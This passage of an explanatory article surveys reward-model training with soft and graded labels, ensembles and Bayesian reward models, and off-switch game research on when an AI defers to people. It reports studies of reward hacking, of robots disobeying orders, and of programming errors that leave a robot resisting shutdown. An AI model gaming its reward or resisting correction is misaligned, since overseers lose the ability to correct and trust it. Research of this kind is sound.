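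Soft labels also leave the two answers' probabilities undetermined, because they fix only the ratio between them. In an example adapted from Asadi and colleagues, the model originally gives A a probability of 2% and B 1%, the label for A is 10/11, and τ is 1. Training then aims to make A 20 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 40% and 2% would achieve this, but so would 0.1% and 0.005%, which would make the preferred answer less likely than before. Asadi and colleagues add a penalty that discourages both probabilities from moving in the same direction.

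### Giving close calls less weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the reward gap in the DPO loss by 2q − 1, which is equivalent to lowering β for that pair. The factor is 0.9 for a 95% label, 0.2 for a 60% label and 0 for a tie. A tie therefore has no effect on training, whereas an ordinary soft label of 50% pulls the two rewards together. A 60% label still pushes the gap up without limit, but its initial push is a fifth as strong as that of a 100% label.

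The experiments used a language model, PaLM 2-L, to produce the labels because people would have cost too much. The researchers asked it which of two answers was better, took the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged them over both orders of the answers. They then trained a smaller model and measured how often its answers beat PaLM 2-L's.

| Task | DPO with verdicts | DPO with ordinary soft labels | Geometric averaging | IPO with verdicts |
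|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Helpful answers | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Harmless answers | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% |

Ordinary soft labels did worse than plain verdicts on three of the four tasks, although they led to the most accurate predictions of which answer the labelling model would prefer. According to the paper, fitting mild preferences accurately leaves the model close to its original behaviour. If the original model often gave mediocre answers, the trained model's most probable answer may still be mediocre. As with label smoothing, a lower τ might have helped. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how often the labelling model preferred each method's answers.

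### Learning what "slightly better" means

Developers have also used graded scales without soft labels. Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the reward gap before computing the loss, up to 3 for "significantly better". HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by up to 3 for strong preferences. With either change, a larger gap still always lowers the loss, so the gap has no finite target.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead model how people choose a point on the scale. Their method divides the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between them along with the rewards. If a grade covers the interval from a to b, and Δ is the reward gap between A and B, the probability of that grade is:

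P(grade | Δ) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function. Suppose "slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and "better" from 1.5 to 3. At a gap of 1, people would answer "slightly better" about 25% of the time, "better" 26% and "significantly better" 12%. They would call the answers equal 20% of the time and prefer B 18%. A single "slightly better" is most likely at a gap of 1, the middle of its interval. "Significantly better" has no upper threshold, so a single one still pushes the estimated gap up without limit.

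The rewards and thresholds can also grow together. If the model places every training example in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large thresholds.

The researchers trained three language models as reward models on two datasets with seven grades, and compared their method with older ones that use margins, scaled losses or soft labels. Their best version had the highest average score in seven of twelve comparisons across two benchmarks. It also predicted grades better than the older methods did with thresholds fitted after training. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it chose the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% and 48.7% for the older methods.

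The new method differed most from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in the size of its mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 benchmark pairs wrongly, scoring the worse answer higher by 3.83 on average. The new method ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50. Part of the difference in gap size is probably due to scale, because the new method's penalty on thresholds also keeps its rewards small. Dividing the size of each model's mistakes by its typical reward gap would have made the comparison fairer.

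To test the method on unreliable labels, Afsharrad and colleagues replaced some of the HelpSteer2 grades with random ones.

| Grades replaced at random | RewardBench score | RM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

They describe the results with 25% of the grades replaced at random as matching those with clean labels, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. A random grade reverses the person's preference three times in seven, so this noise reverses about 11% of the preferences, compared with 20% and 40% in many of the DPO experiments. They did not test an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same noisy data, so the results don't show that grades make training more robust.

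In another test, they moved grades one step up or down. Even when they moved every grade, the RewardBench score was 0.846. They call this a systematic shift, but they chose the direction at random each time, so the errors largely cancelled out. A one-step move also never turns a preference for A into a preference for B.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Ten people might each be 60% sure that A is better, or six might be certain of A and four certain of B. The average label is 60% for A either way, so a reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 between the rewards for A and B. But if everyone is unsure, more time or information might settle the question. If people are certain and disagree, an AI would do better to find out whether the person it is helping prefers A or B.

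*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a reward model has no information about such differences. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering or which instructions they received. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students a lot.

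Suppose 80% of users lose 1 from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 on average. But only 20% of users vote for it, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39.

With more than two options, the result is a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count if it has unlimited data, can represent any rewards, and is trained on every pair equally often. This is because the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

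The Borda count can overrule a majority. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins even though most people prefer A.

| Answer | Beats the first of the others | Beats the second of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, 60% | C, 60% | 60% |
| B | A, 40% | C, 100% | 70% |
| C | A, 40% | B, 0% | 20% |

A beats each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. Soft labels don't help, because the model already has the exact shares.

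This also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first.

The theorem casts doubt on one of the toy results for IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe four answers. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1, DPO favoured the first answer and IPO favoured the fourth. But the fourth has a Borda count of 75% and the first about 50%, so DPO should also favour the fourth if it sees all pairs equally often and trains to completion.

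When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the model usually ranks the options by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. In the Pell Grant example, if low-income students gained only 2 from the information instead of 20, the votes would look the same, but the information's average value would be negative. Grades such as "much better" could reveal some of the difference if both groups used the scale the same way. The average is not always the better guide, however, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

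### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for a bell curve:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values, which lets it represent a split between people who love an answer and people who hate it. In both versions, the spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it can remain no matter how many comparisons the model is trained on.

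They tested this on HH-RLHF, where people judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward model's training data did not include which question people had answered. For the bell-curve version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted rewards after training on only the helpfulness data, 77% on only the harmlessness data, and 53% on both together. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for which one people had used.

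The researchers also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
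| Bell curve, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, scored by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, scored by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread improved results only when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% point of its range, a form of risk-averse choice. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range and therefore a low score. An ordinary model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers tested reward models only on choosing between prepared answers and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

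Researchers have since studied whether comparisons contain enough information to learn the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. Rescaling all the answers together would not change their order, even for a cautious AI. But people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own scale. If a prompt has only two answers, there is also only one number, the share of votes, from which to determine two means and two standard deviations.

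Fang and colleagues solve this by labeling each answer on its own as bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds between these labels are at −1 and 1. If an answer is at least normal 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If it is at least normal 98% of the time and good 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 1. They proved that two thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

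Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better trained language models on four datasets with divided opinions. By contrast, they note that Frick (2025) found that a bell-curve model without the extra labels did about as well as Bradley–Terry. However, Fang and colleagues took their extra labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, which gave each answer one overall score. The spread their model learns may therefore partly reflect how hard that score is to predict, not how much people disagree.

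### Calibration and cost

The accuracy of one person's soft labels depends on how well that person judges their own reliability. If someone is right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, the label leads to a reward gap of 2.20 when 0.85 would be justified. Developers could use questions with known answers to measure how often the person is right at each stated level of confidence, then replace the stated level with the measured accuracy.

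The three-day retest of chatbot answers offers a rough check on verbal grades. It suggests that people gave their usual answer 85% of the time after calling one answer much better, but only 71% after calling it slightly better. The grades were informative, but a 95% label for the strongest preferences would have been too confident. The retest was small, though, and people can be consistently wrong.

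Learned thresholds solve part of this problem, because they let the data determine how large a gap "much better" stands for. But Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds for everyone, so someone who uses "much better" freely has more influence than someone who saves it for extreme cases.

Graded answers may also take more effort. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often choose comparisons because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores. Measuring a share of votes takes even more effort, because many people must judge the same pair. If 60% of people prefer A, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the sample can easily show a tie or a majority for B. With 100 people, the standard error is still about 5 points.

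The same ten votes could instead cover ten different pairs. This may teach a reward model more, because it can learn from many similar pairs that a preference is weak, even if each pair has only one vote. But developers then cannot tell whether people would disagree about a particular pair or the one voter made a mistake.

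## What the AI can do with a reward it is unsure of

An AI that is unsure of the true reward does not necessarily act cautiously. If it maximises expected reward and has no way to learn more, its choices depend only on the average of the rewards it considers possible, as *The Off-Switch Game* notes. When each reward is a weighted sum of features, the proof takes one line:

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

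Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a route ξ, and w lists their weights. The left side is the route's expected reward under the whole posterior. The right side is its reward under a single function that uses the average weights. A robot with only this average function would choose the same route.

Suppose a robot can take a detour, worth 0, or a shortcut across lava. The time saved by the shortcut is worth 2, and the lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The shortcut is worth −8, 2 or 12, which averages 2, so the robot crosses. It would also cross if the three equally likely values for the lava were −1,000, 0 and +1,000.

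Treating the feedback as noisier therefore doesn't change the robot's behaviour if it widens the posterior without moving its mean. Often it also pulls the mean towards the prior mean, but this makes the robot more careful only if the prior already favours caution.

The width of the posterior starts to matter once the robot can ask. If it could learn the lava's value without losing any reward, it would cross in two of the three cases, and its average reward would be about 4.7 instead of 2. With the wider range, the average would be about 335. If the robot can't ask, its designer has to change how the robot weighs good and bad possibilities.

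### Planning for the worst case

In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward functions from the posterior and had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. The shortcut's worst case is −8 and the detour's is 0, so the robot takes the detour and stays off the lava. The researchers point out that it would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold if nobody had told it about gold.

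They compared two ways of finding the worst case:

per route: choose the ξ that maximises min_w Σ_t w · φ(s_t)

per step: choose the ξ that maximises Σ_t min_w w · φ(s_t)

Here s_t is the square the robot occupies at step t. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of mud, and the sample contains two rewards, one giving lava −10 and mud +10 and the other giving the reverse. The route totals 0 under both rewards, so its worst case over the whole route is 0. Taking the worst case at each step instead gives −10 for each square and −20 in total, although neither reward makes both squares bad.

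In the researchers' tests, the more pessimistic method, planning per step, was much more robust than planning per route, and this choice mattered more than any other planning choice. They suspect this is because the sample of rewards is limited. Planning per route protects the robot fully only if a single reward in the sample gives every unfamiliar terrain its worst value. If four unfamiliar terrains each have a one-in-three chance of being bad, 50 samples include such a reward only 46% of the time. Planning per step needs just one bad sample for each terrain, which 50 samples almost always provide. It is also easier to compute, because the robot can replace each square's reward with its minimum across the samples and then plan as usual.

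### Worst compared with what?

The worst case depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Choice feedback can't reveal the right zero point because, under the Boltzmann rule, people's choices depend only on differences in reward. In the lava example, the detour had a value of 0 under all three rewards, but the designer could equally have set the shortcut's value to 0.

| Value of lava | Shortcut, if the detour is 0 | Detour, if the shortcut is 0 |
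|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| +10 | 12 | −12 |
| Worst case | −8 | −12 |

With the detour at 0, the robot takes the detour. With the shortcut at 0, it crosses the lava, because the worst case is now that it misses out on something worth 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Every reward gives the starting position a value of 0, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
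- **The training behaviour.** Every reward gives 0 to the average features that the robot would have met in training while optimising the designer's function, so a very uncertain robot tries to behave as it did there.
- **The other available routes.** The robot subtracts log Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), summed over all routes, from each route's reward. The result is the log of the probability that a noisily rational driver would choose that route.

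The training behaviour worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually still find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. Comparing each route with the others can even lead the robot to cross the lava. If the detour and the shortcut are the only two routes, the detour's worst score is about −12 and the shortcut's is about −8, so the robot takes the shortcut across the lava.

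Conditional value at risk is a compromise between the average and the worst case that averages the reward over only the worst share α of the possibilities. In the lava example, the detour scores 0, and the shortcut scores −8 when α is one third, −3 when α is two thirds and 2 when α is 1. The robot takes the shortcut only if α is above five sixths. The score still depends on the zero point. Brown describes a related approach from his own research, in which an AI hedges between several reward functions inferred from human input instead of trying to identify the right one.

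### Pessimism in language models

Language models raise the same problem because developers train them to earn high scores from a reward model that is sometimes wrong. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That score is likely to be too high. This would not happen on average if each score were the mean of a correct posterior, but an ordinary reward model is a single best fit to the data and does not adjust its scores for uncertainty.

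Pessimistic methods lower the scores of answers the reward model has little data on. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the developer fits a reward model, builds a confidence set around it of other reward models the data could plausibly support, and trains the language model to do well under whichever one scores it lowest. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao published an early version for human feedback in 2023, with bounds that hold for any finite amount of data.

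*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* applies pessimism to best-of-n by choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 3 with a standard error of 2, and another has 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Ordinary best-of-n picks the first. The 5% lower bounds are about −0.3 and 1.7, so the pessimistic version picks the second. The paper proves that how far the chosen answer falls short of the best available one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves the shortfall.

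Developers also need a way to measure the uncertainty, and a common one is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. In his talk *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan described training ten reward models independently on the same standard dataset. The models gave noticeably different scores to the same harmless answer about Superman, and he said such disagreement was common across a large test set. He proposed that training should move the language model less in directions where the reward estimates are more uncertain.

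Coste and colleagues had earlier tested three ways of combining the scores of such an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −τ · ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

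The average is taken over the ensemble's scores r. As in DPO, τ sets how strongly training holds the language model to its original behaviour. To derive the formula, Hahami and colleagues imagined an adversary who can shift probability towards the lowest scores but is penalised for doing so. When τ is very large, the adversary can shift almost no probability, so the result is close to the mean. As τ approaches 0, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

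Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 4 and the other two give it −4. The mean is 2.4.

| τ | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −2.72 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −7.84 |

At τ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers the answer's score far below −4, the lowest score any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few extreme scores can dominate the full formula. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

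Uncertainty can also raise a score. Some researchers treat exp(r/τ) as the probability that an answer is ideal. Averaging that probability over the ensemble gives the example answer an effective reward of 3.78 at τ = 1, compared with a mean of 2.4. Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that assumption. A developer who maximised expected reward, with the same penalty for departing from the original behaviour, would use the mean instead.

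The worst-case rule also depends on where each reward model sets its zero point. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, it will usually supply the lowest score for every answer, and the rule will ignore the rest of the ensemble. Multiplying rewards by a discount also depends on the zero point. A factor of one quarter turns a reward of −4 into −1, so a bad answer looks better if the reward model is unsure about it. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) use this kind of discount in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks as uncertainty grows. They chose this over subtracting a penalty because, in DPO, the penalties for the two answers in a pair can cancel out. Their method did better than plain DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small language model.

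### When reward models make the same mistake

An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with ones from different pretraining runs. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, others from the same pretraining run also overrated its choice. Models from different runs agreed much less. The paper concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

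Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors cost. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of this many independent models:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and the figure stays below two however many models are added.

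They also bounded how much the winning answer's score overstates its quality. If the error in the ensemble's score has variance v and the developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v · ln K), apart from any offset that applies to every answer. Suppose each model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and K is 100. The bound is 3.0 for a single model and 0.96 for ten models with independent errors, but it is still 2.3 for ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

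Disagreement between models can't reveal the part of the error that they all share. Suppose every model in an ensemble overrates long answers by 3. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were worth 3 more, so no penalty based on those scores can correct the mistake. Afrin and Shihab proved this in general and concluded that developers need outside evidence of quality. Two judges with independent errors are enough, but a single stronger judge is not, because its random errors look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. The researchers suggest pairing methods that work differently, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate language model.

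In an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit, and the researchers averaged the judgments instead of using a pessimistic rule. Even so, the result shows that using models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors.

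### Bayesian reward models

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers build the uncertainty into a single model. For instance, a developer can keep a posterior over the weights in the model's last layer, which gives a mean and a variance for each answer's reward in a single pass. *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compares such designs and examines how the architecture and training settings affect the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

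In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a set of factors whose strengths are uncertain and can't be negative. To get the reward, their model multiplies each strength by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are also uncertain and non-negative, and they are the same for all answers. The priors push most strengths and weights towards 0, so a factor affects the reward only when there is good evidence for it.

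The researchers trained versions of a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 40,000 comparisons and measured how often each one ranked test pairs correctly.

| Test | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Ensemble | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8% | 68.5% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

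The advantage was smaller with a newer version of Gemma, where accuracy on the held-out comparisons rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. The Bayesian model was also more robust to wrong labels. With 40% label noise, it beat the ordinary model by up to 16.7% and did about as well as the ordinary model did with 10% to 20% noise.

The Bayesian model also relied less on length. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. The members of an ensemble of ordinary reward models could all have had this bias. But the priors may explain more of the improvement than the uncertainty does. InfoRM, an earlier method that filters out irrelevant features in a different way, scored 83.9% on HHH Alignment, slightly more than the Bayesian model.

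Duan and colleagues then used a larger Bayesian reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of cases and the original model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time on average, although one of them was nearly evenly split, at 52% to 42%. These comparisons show that the training helped, but not that an ordinary reward model would have done worse, because they tested the trained model against the original.

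Some of the largest reported reductions in reward hacking come from much simpler settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* discounts rewards when the reward model may not have seen similar situations or the people who labelled the data may have been inconsistent. On grid worlds, this cut reward-hacking incidents by 93.6%, and safety violations stayed close to zero with up to 30% noise in the labels. The experiments also included simulated robots, but not language models.

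### Asking before acting

A cautious AI gives up good opportunities along with bad ones. It can avoid that loss by asking people, but only if it knows when to ask, and disagreement within an ensemble of reward models may be a poor guide. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which asking people about the examples where reward models disagreed worked no better than asking about examples chosen at random.

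*The Off-Switch Game* models a robot's decision about whether to ask a person before acting. The robot does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

If the person allows every action with a positive value and stops every harmful one, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. An uncertain reward is not equivalent to its average here, because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

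*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes that the value of booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

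### How assumed noise can weaken deference

People make mistakes with off switches too. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. If she is right, asking is worth 18 on average. If she always gave the wrong answer, she would reject every good booking and approve every bad one, and asking would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. The expected value of asking is therefore:

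18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This beats the 10 from booking at once only if e is below 8/26, or about 31%. A robot that assumes a higher error rate books without asking. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Possible values of the action | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
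| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Neth uses the range from −10 to 90 to argue that deference is fragile. Errors above 1.2% seem plausible, since the robot may mishear Alice, or Alice may mislead it or deceive herself about what she wants.

The kind of error also matters, because a person who follows the Boltzmann rule errs mainly when little is at stake. If an action's value could be anywhere from −10 to 90, asking such a person is worthwhile as long as they decide wrongly less than about 8% of the time. For someone whose chance of error is constant, the limit is 1.2%. An error floor, which protects an AI from misclicks in comparisons, can therefore make it much less likely to obey a stop command.

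For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², *The Off-Switch Game* gives the advantage of waiting as:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The noise the robot assumes can raise or lower Δ. Distrusting earlier feedback keeps σ² large, which increases the first term, while distrusting the person's decision at the switch makes π flatter, which reduces that term.

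Suppose the robot assumes that approvals and stop commands have the same error rate. An action is worth either 1 or −1, the robot starts at even odds, and people have already approved the action twice. When told to stop, the robot waits only if its probability that the action is bad, before counting the command, is higher than the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, two approvals leave a 0.3% chance that the action is bad. At 20%, they leave a 5.9% chance, which is still well below the error rate. Two approvals outweigh one stop command at any shared error rate below 50%, so raising the rate within that range never makes the robot wait.

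The robot does wait if it assumes that people err 20% of the time in ordinary feedback but only 5% of the time at the switch. After a third approval, the chance that the action is bad falls to 1.5%, and the robot no longer waits.

A designer might therefore want the robot to treat stop commands as more reliable than they are. Neth doubts that deliberately giving an AI an inaccurate picture of people is a promising way to make it defer to them. An AI that ignores the possibility that signals are misleading would do badly at tasks that require understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so companies would be unlikely to use it for important work. This objection is weaker if the inaccurate assumption applies only to the off switch.

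Distrusting earlier feedback too much also makes an AI less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* considers a designer who programs a robot to treat a customer's feedback as noisier than it is. The robot has a stronger incentive to wait, but it knows less about which action to propose. The robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from too much uncertainty grew as the researchers increased the number of possible actions from one to four and then eight.

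### When a robot should disobey

The off-switch model does not specify how the robot forms its beliefs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from that person's orders. In each round the person orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks is best. The paper proves that a robot that has a correct model and acts on the average of its posterior does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person sometimes errs, it does better than the always-obedient robot, but only by sometimes disobeying.

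This result depends on the robot's model being right, so Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong, including when it has the wrong β. A wrong β can change what the robot does if it acts on the average of its posterior. But a robot that acts on the single reward that best fits the orders behaves the same whatever β it assumes, because larger inferred rewards cancel a lower β. Deliberately lowering β therefore doesn't make that robot more obedient.

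The best-fit robot has another advantage early on. It obeys the first order whenever some reward it considers possible would make that order the best choice, as long as the rewards it considers can be large enough. Under the same conditions, a robot that uses the posterior average may still disobey if its prior strongly favors a different action.

Missing features were more dangerous than a wrong β. When the robot's model left out something the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than necessary but still did better than if it had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

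They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had it seen only that order. A best-fit robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary best-fit robot when features were missing and equally well when they were not.

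*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) replies that a check of this kind works only if the rest of the robot's model is sound. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The paper considers a programming mistake that reverses the sign of the reward in the robot's model, leaving the robot no incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. It argues that programmers could make many other mistakes with similar effects, and that a system protected against some of them would still resist shutdown because of the others.

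Neth also distinguishes asking for information from deferring. A robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring the person's answer. With values from −10 to 90 and an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the robot books regardless of what Alice says. An AI that maximises expected reward never lowers its expected reward by listening if listening itself carries no penalty, but this doesn't give people control over it.

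Caution can even discourage an AI from asking. Neth notes that agents which give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. In the lava example, this could happen if a worst-case planner can let a person choose the route, and the person errs with a small probability e. If the detour's reward is set to 0, deferring is worth −8e in the worst case, where the lava is harmful and the person might wrongly approve the shortcut. The detour is worth 0 for certain, so the robot takes it without asking. If the shortcut's reward is set to 0 instead, deferring is worth −12e in the worst case, and the robot crosses the lava without asking. An expected-reward planner would defer in both cases if e were below about 36%.

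*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines learning and deferring in one model. A person first sends the robot a set of comparisons. The robot estimates the person's preferences from them and then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. If the person sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone isn't always enough. If deferring carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who never errs.

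In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes deferred, and three different approximations led to similar decisions. An ordinary reward model also gives only a single estimate, so a robot that relied on such a model and reasoned the same way would never defer.

The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action will do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the person knows their preferences, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is likely to be. Even a perfectly rational person can stop a good action if they lack some fact, so an AI that has the fact may treat them much like someone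 who makes mistakes.

An AI might also learn to defer without being uncertain about the reward. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, while a person chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. The AI learns when asking earns more reward than acting. The designer then has to make sure the rewards favour asking in the situations where it matters.

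## Errors that are systematic rather than random

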